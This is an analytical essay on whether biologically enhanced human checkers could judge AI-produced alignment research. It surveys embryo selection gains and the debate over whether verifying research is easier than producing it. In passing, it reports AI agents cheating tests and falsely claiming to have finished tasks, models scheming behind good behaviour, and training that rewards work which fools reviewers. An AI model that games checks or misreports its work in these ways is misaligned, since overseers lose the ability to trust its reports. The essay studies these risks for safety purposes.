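# Enhanced Humans as Checkers of AI-Produced Alignment Research

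## What is being checked, and what a smarter checker would be

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Until recently, people did all of it. AI companies now give a growing part to AI systems, and when those systems produce the ideas, experiments, proofs or arguments, the work is called automated alignment research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that the motive is for safety research to keep pace as AI systems take over more of the building of AI systems. In the same post, it called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

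People therefore have to decide which pieces of this research are sound enough to build on. If they cannot tell good research from research that only looks good, a company may rely on a mistake when it trains its next model. One proposed remedy is to make these people more intelligent by biological means, so that they can judge work that today's researchers cannot.

### Two pieces of alignment research

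A language model will sometimes assert, when a user presses it, something that contradicts the answer it gives when nobody does. Researchers count this as deception, and they have tests for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the study behind Anthropic's post, set AI agents to reduce it in a small model, Gemma-2-2B. An agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, writes the method down before any result comes in, and trains the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scores the trained model on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). For each benchmark it works out how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

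closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts out honest on 40% of the items and ends on 70% has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so a method that leaves even one benchmark score unchanged gets zero. The researchers also reject any method that measurably damages the model's general abilities. They report success on deception and nine other failures. A person checking such a result can rerun the training, search the training data for test questions, and ask whether the benchmark measures deception.

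Now suppose that the laboratory wants to train a model with ten times the computing power, and an AI system writes a twenty-page case that the larger model will also be honest. The AI system argues that the present model's honesty is a general habit rather than a set of memorised answers, because it extends to subjects that the training never covered. It adds that nothing in the planned training rewards concealment, and concludes that the larger model will keep the habit. Each step sounds reasonable, but a model that is honest only because it cannot yet lie undetected would have produced the same test results. The difference would matter in the larger model, which does not exist yet, so no test available today settles the question. A person has to read the argument and judge whether it holds.

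Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly to avoid this kind of difficulty. Their examples of alignment tasks that are hard to supervise are extracting knowledge that is in a model but missing from its outputs, and scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work.

### How much of this AI systems do in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher, which could also work on alignment. It said that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

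OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. It estimated that between March and October, the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Success varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that consisted of monitoring a training run, and at 25% of those that consisted of writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) pointed out a problem for checkers, which is that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A Russian summary by the technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported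 that OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in their part of the company's latest models, while the models helped to carry them out.

These are Anthropic's measurements of itself, but METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes two reservations from METR: it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, and it said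 the speed-up might hold only for well-specified tasks. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

How to read the trend is a matter of dispute. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that the company has already crossed it. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

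*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test that points the other way. The researchers gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result fits OpenAI's account, in which agents do bounded pieces of work and people choose the questions and judge the answers.

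### Checkers and their range

A checker is a person who decides whether a piece of AI-produced research is sound enough to rely on. Some checkers follow a set procedure such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person, usually called the judge, reads the arguments and picks the winner.

The most important error is passing unsound work as sound. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsound outputs that a checker passes. Suppose a checker reads 200 reports, 40 of them unsound, and passes 6 of the unsound ones. Her false acceptance rate is 15%. If she also passes all 160 sound reports, about 4% of the reports she passes are unsound. If 160 of the 200 reports were unsound instead, the same rate would let through 24 unsound reports along with the 40 sound ones, so more than a third of the reports she passed would be unsound. A low false acceptance rate is also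 not enough by itself, since a checker who rejects everything has a rate of zero.

A checker's *checkable range* is the set of AI outputs they can sort into sound and unsound with an acceptable error rate. The acceptable rate depends on the stakes, and the range differs from person to person.

An AI system tries 150 training methods and reports the best one, which cut deceptive answers by five percentage points. Suppose that in truth none of the 150 did anything. Every measurement carries some random error, and if the typical error is two points, the luckiest of 150 useless methods will on average appear to bring an improvement of slightly more than five. A checker who sees this asks how many methods the system tried, and has the winner measured again on fresh questions. Another checker sees a tidy experiment with a positive result and passes it. The report lies inside the first person's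 range and outside the second's, and the second has no warning that anything is amiss. (The example is close to life: Chen and colleagues caution that one of their own figures is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore biased upwards.)

The first checker may have caught the flaw because a statistics course had covered it. That would be domain expertise, meaning knowledge and practised skill in one field. Or she may never have seen the problem before and worked it out while reading, which looks more like general intelligence, the ability biological enhancement aims to increase.

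### General intelligence, IQ and the standard deviation

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at continuing number series or rotating shapes in their head. General intelligence is the common factor behind this pattern, and an IQ score is an estimate of it.

Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, at 15 points. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average, and scores farther out become rarer at an increasing rate. The rarities below are calculated from this curve alone.

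| Distance above average | IQ | How rare (this high or higher) | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |

The last row is somewhat suspect because "+6 SD" extrapolates far beyond the data. Test makers calibrate an IQ test on a few thousand people, so nobody has measured where the one-in-a-billion person stands.

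A more basic limit affects every row. IQ ranks people and does not measure ability in units, the way a scale measures weight in kilograms. A test maker puts the raw scores of the calibration group in order and assigns IQ values that follow a normal curve. Someone with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as someone with 70, and the step from 100 to 115 may not be as large in ability as the step from 145 to 160. Similarly, the finishing order of a marathon shows who beat 999 out of 1,000 runners but not by how many minutes. For an enhanced human, "+6 SD" describes where that person would stand in the present ranking, but we cannot work out from it how many more flawed arguments they would catch.

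### What biology can add

An enhanced human here means a person whose general intelligence has been raised by biological means. Parents can choose among embryos. Scientists could alter or assemble the genome from which a child grows, and doctors could treat an adult, for instance by editing genes in brain cells.

Only embryo selection is on sale. A laboratory reads the genome of each embryo a couple has from in vitro fertilisation and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score for IQ. The couple then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among their embryos, multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is expected to exceed the average, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos.

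Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the first systematic estimate of the gain from embryo selection in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They estimated about 4 IQ points for the better of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 19 for the best of a hundred and 24 for the best of a thousand. These figures imply a spread of 7.5 points in predicted IQ among siblings, much more than could be predicted with the polygenic scores available then. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) used real scores and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points.

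Scores have improved since then. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) cites one that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. About half of the variation in such a score lies between siblings, which gives an SD of 3.7 IQ points and a gain of five to six points for the best of ten embryos. But this calculation assumes that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers, and it probably works less well. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam and colleagues, 2019) found that predictions of intelligence and school achievement were on average 60% stronger between families than within them. If the same discount applies here, the gain falls to about 3.5 points. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics was advertising a gain of more than six points. All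 of these figures put the gain from selecting among ten embryos well under half an SD. A gain of five points would move someone from the top 1 in 44 to about the top 1 in 100.

The larger estimates are for techniques that do not work yet. Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for such research and wants people at +7 SD, estimates that raising a genome by 10 SDs on today's polygenic scores would raise IQ by more than 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points. He assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range found in living people. He says nobody yet knows how to put a cell with such a genome into the state from which a healthy child can develop. For gene editing in adult brains, he gives an optimistic ceiling of +2 or +3 SDs, because many cells would not receive the edits and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood.

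No enhanced checker exists. Nobody has shown that a treatment can raise an adult's general intelligence by nearly these amounts, and any child born after selection for IQ is still far too young to review research. So the evidence comes from theory and from ordinary people who differ in ability and training.

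## The argument that AI-produced alignment research is only as good as its checkers

Some writers on AI safety hold that AI systems cannot do the work of making later systems safe unless people can tell whether that work is sound. Put in steps, the argument for enhanced checkers runs as follows:

1. AI systems will produce far more alignment research than people can.
2. Some of this research will be wrong and look right.
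3. Nobody can safely test its most important claims before relying on them.
4. Human judgement therefore decides which research a laboratory accepts, and also what the laboratory trains its AI systems to produce.
5. Present human judgement is not good enough for this.
6. People of higher general intelligence would judge better.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) defend something close to premises 1 to 5, but they do not discuss making people more intelligent. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The best-known defenders of premise 6 are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They also hold an unusually strong form of premise 5.

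### More research, with errors that are harder to see

There are few human researchers, and they work slowly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith wants AI systems that can do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, so that safety work doesn't fall behind.

Bowkis and colleagues sketch how a laboratory might use AI agents in alignment research. People and AI agents study the next model together and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If this overall safety assessment is good enough, the laboratory deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. People do a smaller share of the work in each round. A mistaken assessment can therefore put a flawed model on the team that writes the next assessment.

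This can go wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such tasks have no honest solution, so these figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues also grant that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. In the small test by Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, the reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents had written.

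Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose half of an AI system's unsound reports contain a statistical slip, which a checker catches 90% of the time, and the other half rest on a bad assumption, which she catches 10% of the time. Out of 100 unsound reports, she passes 50, of which 5 contain a slip and 45 a bad assumption. The laboratory then trains the system to write more reports like the ones she passed. If its next 100 unsound reports have the same mix of errors as those 50, she will pass 82 of them. Her false acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 82%, although she is as good a checker as before. Training may well have made unsound reports rarer, since most of the slips are gone, but most of those that remain contain the kind of error she usually misses. If the laboratory measured her false acceptance rate before the training, its figure is now much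 too low.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and calls the file "scheming_test.py". The file name then reveals the purpose of the test to any model that can see it.

Sound papers can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a safety assessment rests on three results, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. All three will mislead in one case out of a thousand if these chances are independent, but may do so in one case out of ten if the results depend on the same doubtful assumption. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, and such dependencies are harder to find in an assessment that draws on thousands of their papers. A checker who read the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

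### What nobody can test in advance

Most sciences recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists eventually gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, and the delay did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this kind of correction. A laboratory cannot test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious damage, so it has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models with planted flaws, or measurements of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge what these results mean for the model the laboratory wants to deploy.

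A good benchmark reduces the role of judgement, which is one reason Anthropic set its agents to work on problems that benchmarks can measure. But people still have to decide how far to trust the benchmark. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports experiments on ten such problems, lists among its limitations that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. The experiments also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a laboratory would want to know before training a more capable model in the same way.

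Some work can be benchmarked only against people's opinions. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers to measure how well AI models judge research proposals. Researchers often disagree about proposals, so Anthropic looked for cases where they agree, and it scores a model by how often it agrees with the researchers. This measure is stable, but experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether.

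A laboratory may use human checkers' verdicts both to decide which papers to accept and to reward the AI system that writes them. An isolated mistake lets in one bad paper, but if checkers consistently miss the same flaw, the system learns to write papers with that flaw.

This argument may apply to only part of alignment research. Carlsmith thinks that much of the field resembles ordinary science, with experiments and mathematics, and that humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating that kind of work. He is less confident about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it and which has a much weaker record in philosophy and futurism. If he is right, laboratories could already automate much of the field with reasonable safety and use the results to improve how they check the rest. The argument for enhanced checkers would then apply mainly to conceptual work,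 such as a written case that a model too dangerous to test will be honest.

### Whether people know when they have a solution

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people today believed they had solved the alignment problem, their belief would not be good evidence that they had, because they are not intelligent enough. They accept that the problem probably has a solution, but think people would feel much the same whether or not they had found it.

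Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with alchemists. Nuclear physics makes it possible to turn lead into gold by changing the nuclei of lead atoms. Alchemists were reliably fooled by their mystical insights, even though having such an insight is very different from knowing how to make gold, and ought to feel different too. The two think modern scientists have the same weakness to a lesser degree: they grow attached to their theories and give them up only after the evidence has contradicted them many times, if at all. This usually does little harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a superintelligent AI, the first serious mistake could kill everyone.

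The comparison is suggestive, but it does not measure how often present researchers are wrong. Alchemists worked without modern chemistry or statistics. Mathematicians can usually tell a proof from a failed attempt without experiments, because they agree on what a proof is. How well the comparison applies depends largely on whether alignment research is more like alchemy or mathematics, and parts of it may well be like each. One could partly test the claim by counting how many of the methods that alignment researchers were confident about held up, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such count.

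Their examples also differ from a checker's work, because scientists who cling to a pet theory are judging their own ideas. A checker has not spent years on the AI system's research and may find it easier to reject. But a checker who works for a company waiting to release a model may have other reasons to want the research to be sound.

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that some of his analysis was certain to be mistaken, and that noticing and fixing the flaws would take the same ability as writing the list unprompted. If the same is true of alignment research in general, hardly anyone can check work they could not have produced. Much therefore depends on whether checking is easier than producing. One commenter responded with five safety concerns that he thought were missing from the list. The reply was that the list was meant for more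 central difficulties. Evidently, even people who know the field well can disagree about whether someone has found a gap.

Premise 5 requires only that checkers' errors lean in the same direction on some question that matters for safety. Independent errors are much less of a problem because they cancel out. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the judges all share one bias, asking 101 of them is little better than asking one.

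### A foundation that trains an AI on its own verdicts

In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post by a safety researcher who writes as joshc, Yudkowsky described what happens when such a bias gets into training. He asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could get an AI system whose alignment arguments they have reason to trust.

His example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, as it was in 2020. Suppose that the foundation expects human-level AI in about 2050, and that this belief rests on social conformity more than on evidence. It would like to have an AI system that is honest enough to point this out. However, it may train the system only on material it has produced itself, and on nothing from MIRI. Whenever it runs an essay contest to learn what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to somebody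 who reassures them that the risk from AI is even smaller than they thought. An AI system that learns from these judges' verdicts will learn to write reassuring essays. (Another commenter thought the example unfair to the foundation's forecasts, but it works with any panel whose errors lean one way.)

People can train a machine learning system to produce solutions if they can verify that the solutions work. If they cannot, training also rewards outputs that exploit flaws in their judgement. Yudkowsky added that MIRI would face the same problem if it trained an AI system on its own verdicts.

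Joshc agreed that training an AI system to say what its trainers want to hear would fail. He first suggested having an AI system faithfully simulate a top researcher working for three months. Copies of this simulation would create and check one that works for six months, and the chain would continue until the simulations could do decades of work. Each simulation would have to judge a successor only slightly more capable than itself. One commenter compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Another objected that some thinking has to happen in sequence, so many copies working for three months cannot always replace one working for six. Joshc conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best and said he had meant it as an illustration.

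He actually expected developers to train AI systems somewhat smarter than themselves, largely on tasks with known answers, and to add some scalable oversight at the end. A commenter replied that this still leaves a version of Yudkowsky's question, which is why anyone should trust a system that learned from easily checked tasks to do well on tasks that aren't easy to check.

In response, joshc proposed training the AI system on how careful people improve their views, and then letting it work for longer than people could. The developer would watch how the system revises its views in response to new evidence, and check whether the most reasonable people would revise theirs in the same way. If they would, and if the system is not hiding bad intentions behind good behaviour, joshc would expect its eventual conclusions to be about as good as those people would reach with the same amount of work.

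Under this proposal, the foundation's judges would stop grading essays about when human-level AI will arrive. They might instead show the system a surprising new result, such as a model passing a difficult test years ahead of forecasts, and grade how it revises its estimate. Judges who would dismiss an early date might still recognise a sensible revision, and many such revisions could lead to that date. This makes the proposal better than grading conclusions, but it fails if the judges are so attached to their own answer that every step away from it looks unreasonable.

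The question about generalisation also remains. A developer can watch the system revise its views in cases she can follow. She then has to infer that it will reason equally well when the work would take people decades and she could not judge the answers. Nobody has checked that inference, and she cannot check it from answers she is unable to judge. Bowkis and colleagues similarly note that when nobody can evaluate performance on a hard task, researchers must predict how training on easier tasks will carry over. They regard this as an open research problem, but still count generalisation as one of the two leading approaches, along with scalable oversight.

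Joshc's condition that the system must not be hiding bad intentions faces a similar difficulty. He suggested an experiment in which developers train the system against one detection tool and use a second to check whether the problem is gone. A commenter answered that the developers would mostly not know whether they had removed the problem or only its visible signs. Joshc agreed that such research is tricky and requires a lot of paranoia, but he thought that experiments could make progress on it.

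### What higher intelligence is supposed to add

If today's checkers cannot judge alignment research well enough, a laboratory has no good reason to rely on AI-produced research about claims that nobody can safely test. Some of that research may be correct, but the laboratory cannot tell which part. Producing more of it does not help, and training AI on the same checkers' verdicts may make the problem worse.

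This argument does not depend on enhanced humans, and it leaves several options open. Researchers could look for safe ways to test claims that now depend on judgement, or find methods of scalable oversight that make up for the checkers' weaknesses. Developers could also decide not to build the system. If even AIs that do research as well as the best humans cannot solve the problem, or if people cannot build such AIs safely, Carlsmith sees two options. People could never build superintelligence, or they could use what he calls enhanced human labour, which also includes computer emulations of human brains. He supports careful work on enhancement but fears that, if AI develops quickly, relying on enhancement would require holding back AI for too long.

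Premise 6, that more capable people would judge better, needs separate evidence. Some problems that no one alive today can solve would be no easier for someone more intelligent. No meteorologist can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon three months from now, and a more intelligent one could not either, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow too fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their hope on Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a small amount of evidence, where most scientists would have needed repeated correction from new evidence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they do not. Such people would still make plenty of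 mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a possibility, and Einstein's career gives it only partial support. He spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never succeeded, so even his ability did not reliably tell him which of his ideas would work.

Premise 6 is also a rather modest claim as it stands. A checker who passes 30% of unsound reports is better than one who passes 40%, but is still too unreliable when a single error could be catastrophic. How much enhancement would be enough is a separate question.

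Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve the alignment problem themselves, not check AI systems' work. The enhanced people would do this over years or decades, after governments have stopped the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the plan could work alongside continued AI development, and they see no way at present to check whether an AI system's alignment proposal is safe. Anyone who uses their view to support enhanced checkers has to assume that people who know when their own ideas work can also tell when an AI system's ideas work, even after training has shaped those ideas to win human approval.

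## Whether checking is easier than producing, and for whom

If people could judge only research they could have produced themselves, they could no longer check AI systems' work once those systems became better researchers than they are. Enhanced checkers could continue for longer, but only until AI systems overtook them too.

### Puzzles with a written test

Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku in a few minutes by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Solving it usually takes much longer, and the difference grows with the size of the grid. Brian Hayes wrote in a reply to readers of American Scientist that the worst-case difficulty of solving seems to grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The work of checking grows only in proportion to the number of cells.

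Factorisation is also easier to check than to do. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, one can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until reaching 89, the 24th prime and the first that works. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication. When the numbers have many hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method for finding the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

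NP is the class of problems for which a fixed procedure can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a procedure can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, though nobody has proved it. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson puts the question in everyday terms by asking whether it is harder to solve a maths problem yourself than to check someone else's solution.

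Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that checking is generally easier than producing. His examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people who can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He claimed that the principle also holds for academic research, including alignment research.

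The class NP in computer science gives less support than it seems to for the claim that checking is easier than producing, because computer scientists define it to include only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) quoted a narrower version of the claim: "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Complexity theory does not establish whether a written case for a model's honesty can be checked quickly.

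For some tasks, checking takes as long as producing, or longer. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

### Refrigerators and contractors' code

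In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks most practical problems have no written test. For example, he does not know how to write a program that would recognise the best refrigerator for him by his own long-term values. A mathematical proof that some refrigerator is the best would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

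More computing power would not solve this. As a commenter pointed out, if Wentworth could write down a function that scored each refrigerator, a computer could score them all and pick the best one, so the problem would be as easy to solve as to check. Complexity theory is about how many steps a written procedure takes, and here there is no written procedure.

Wentworth's other example is a contractor who delivers a large piece of software. The buyer wants it to do what he had in mind and to have no security holes. Formal verification tools can prove that a program meets a specification, but Wentworth expects that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the program. He also expects that a security expert would distrust the tools' assumptions. Clicking through the program for a week would not show that it is secure, because an attacker will try inputs the buyer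 would never think of.

Wei's example of an easy check is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can see whether it works. The same program can also be hard to check, since a layperson can see whether the photos load but not whether strangers can read private messages. Wentworth thinks a single property that is hard to verify and necessary for survival is enough to block the outsourcing of alignment research. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI system.

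A commenter objected that Wentworth had argued against "checking is easy" when the claim was "checking is easier than producing". A refrigerator's hidden defects, on this view, count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. This reply is fair if the question is whether to delegate the work or do it oneself. But a laboratory deciding whether to rely on a safety case needs more, because its checker may find the case a hundred times easier to review than to write and still miss a fatal flaw.

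### What the checker brings

The difficulty of a check also depends on who does it. In the comments on his earlier post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth described an uncle in the septic business who had hired someone to write a simple app to track customers, and the app was a mess. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, objected that people can notice slow, buggy software without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed, but he replied that telling which developers are competent does require being able to code. The uncle could recognise the failure once he was using the app, whereas someone checking the alignment claims that matter most has to recognise a failure before anyone relies on the work.

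Checking is often quick because somebody has already done much of the work. Wei gives the examples of answer keys for competition mathematics and test cases for programming exercises. Earlier work also makes ciphers easier to check, though less completely. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in 2022 that there was "basically no question" that recognising good encryption systems is easier than designing them. Another commenter asked him to consider AES, a widely used cipher, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what makes a cipher good, including discovering the attacks it has to withstand. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

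On this view, a cryptographer today can judge a new cipher fairly quickly because she inherits decades of work on attacks. Alignment researchers have a much shorter list of known failures to check against. Wentworth similarly concludes that as people come to understand alignment better, they will be able to hand over more alignment research to AI systems.

A checker also has to deal with whatever techniques the producer chose, while the producer can keep to ones they know well. This is one reason programmers sometimes find it easier to write code than to review a colleague's. An AI system that has read the literature of every field can choose from far more techniques than any colleague could.

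### Wentworth's counting argument

The fullest dispute about whether checking is easier than producing took place in 2022, under Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike proposed building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones, which he called a minimal viable product for alignment. (Carlsmith later adopted the term for his own account of automated alignment research.) The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Leike said he found it much easier to evaluate whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000.

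In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth raised the same objection as Yudkowsky, that selecting for a reviewer's approval also rewards work that fools the reviewer. Christiano answered that this depends on the field. He said that people in mathematics, physics and computer science recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, and he placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth thought checking is easy in those fields because they have precise formulations of the things they study, which alignment lacks. Christiano replied that people can recognise a good formulation more easily than invent one.

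Wentworth then used a counting argument to claim that nearly all possible ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator are bad. Being good is a complicated requirement beyond looking good, and each such requirement shrinks the number of documents exponentially. Wentworth added that giving the evaluator assistance makes little difference to the argument.

Another commenter put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct. Then only about one promising proposal in 10^30 is correct. More review time would reduce the number of convincing proposals, by the commenter's guess from 2^250 after Christiano had thought for a day to 2^150 after five years. That would still leave about 10^15 convincing proposals for every correct one.

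Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to human authors. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost all of it is persuasive but bad, a conclusion he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He also thought that any argument in which the evaluator's intelligence makes no difference must be missing the key considerations. Wentworth answered that he did not regard the evaluator's intelligence as a key consideration. Christiano replied that people's ability to evaluate claims about alignment "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it. He thought it obviously wrong to claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux.

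Much of the case for enhanced checkers depends on who is right. If a checker's ability hardly matters until it is nearly perfect, a realistic improvement achieves very little.

### Where the count applies

Published mathematics offers a test of the counting argument. Suppose a correct proof has 1,000 places where someone could insert an error that a referee would miss. Different combinations of these errors give 2^1000 − 1 flawed proofs that would all convince the referee, so almost none of the possible documents that look like a proof of this theorem are correct. But mathematicians do not choose at random among convincing documents. They try to prove the theorem, and a correct proof is usually convincing too, so the count does not imply that almost all published proofs are wrong.

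The count therefore shows little unless we know how the AI system arrives at its proposals. Suppose an enhanced checker accepts only one in a thousand of the unsound proposals that fool today's checkers. If the system picks at random from every proposal that today's checkers would accept, the chance that an accepted proposal is sound rises from one in 10^30 to one in 10^27, which is still negligible. But if one in 100 of the system's proposals is sound before checking, the same improvement can turn an accepted proposal from probably unsound to very likely sound. Wentworth's conclusion fits a system that searches only for approval, while Christiano's fits one that mostly tries to do the work and often fails.

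In response to the comparison with human authors, Wentworth argued that a person who writes a proposal can see how they arrived at it, and can trust the process as well as the result. They can also explain that process to readers who know what to look for, and people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. He argued that an AI system's thinking may be so unlike ours that faking a train of thought people can follow would be easier for it than to actually reason that way. Someone else in the thread observed that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have come from a search for whatever gets past reviewers. People may therefore accept a colleague's proposal partly because they trust the colleague, which weakens the argument in Leike's post that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals even with AI help, they will be unable to adopt good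 proposals from humans either.

A checker's approval cannot be the only thing that makes proposals sound, and this part of the counting argument holds up. The commenter who gave the illustrative numbers concluded that selecting harder for appearance will not close a gap of 2^100, but that something else might, such as a system that works like the most truthful human researchers. Another commenter suggested training a system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for good reviews. That should make deceptive proposals no more common than they are now, but it offers no obvious way to produce research much better than what people already write.

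Christiano also thought that in a short evaluation, fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work. In a long one, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, he predicted that good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass, depending on the kind of work. If he is right, a more capable checker filters out bad proposals and also makes honest work the better strategy for the system that writes them. The prediction is plausible, but nobody in the thread offered evidence on how long an evaluation would have to be.

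### Leike's two claims

Leike agreed with Wentworth that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from those that only look good. He distinguished two versions of the claim that proposals are easier to evaluate than to generate.

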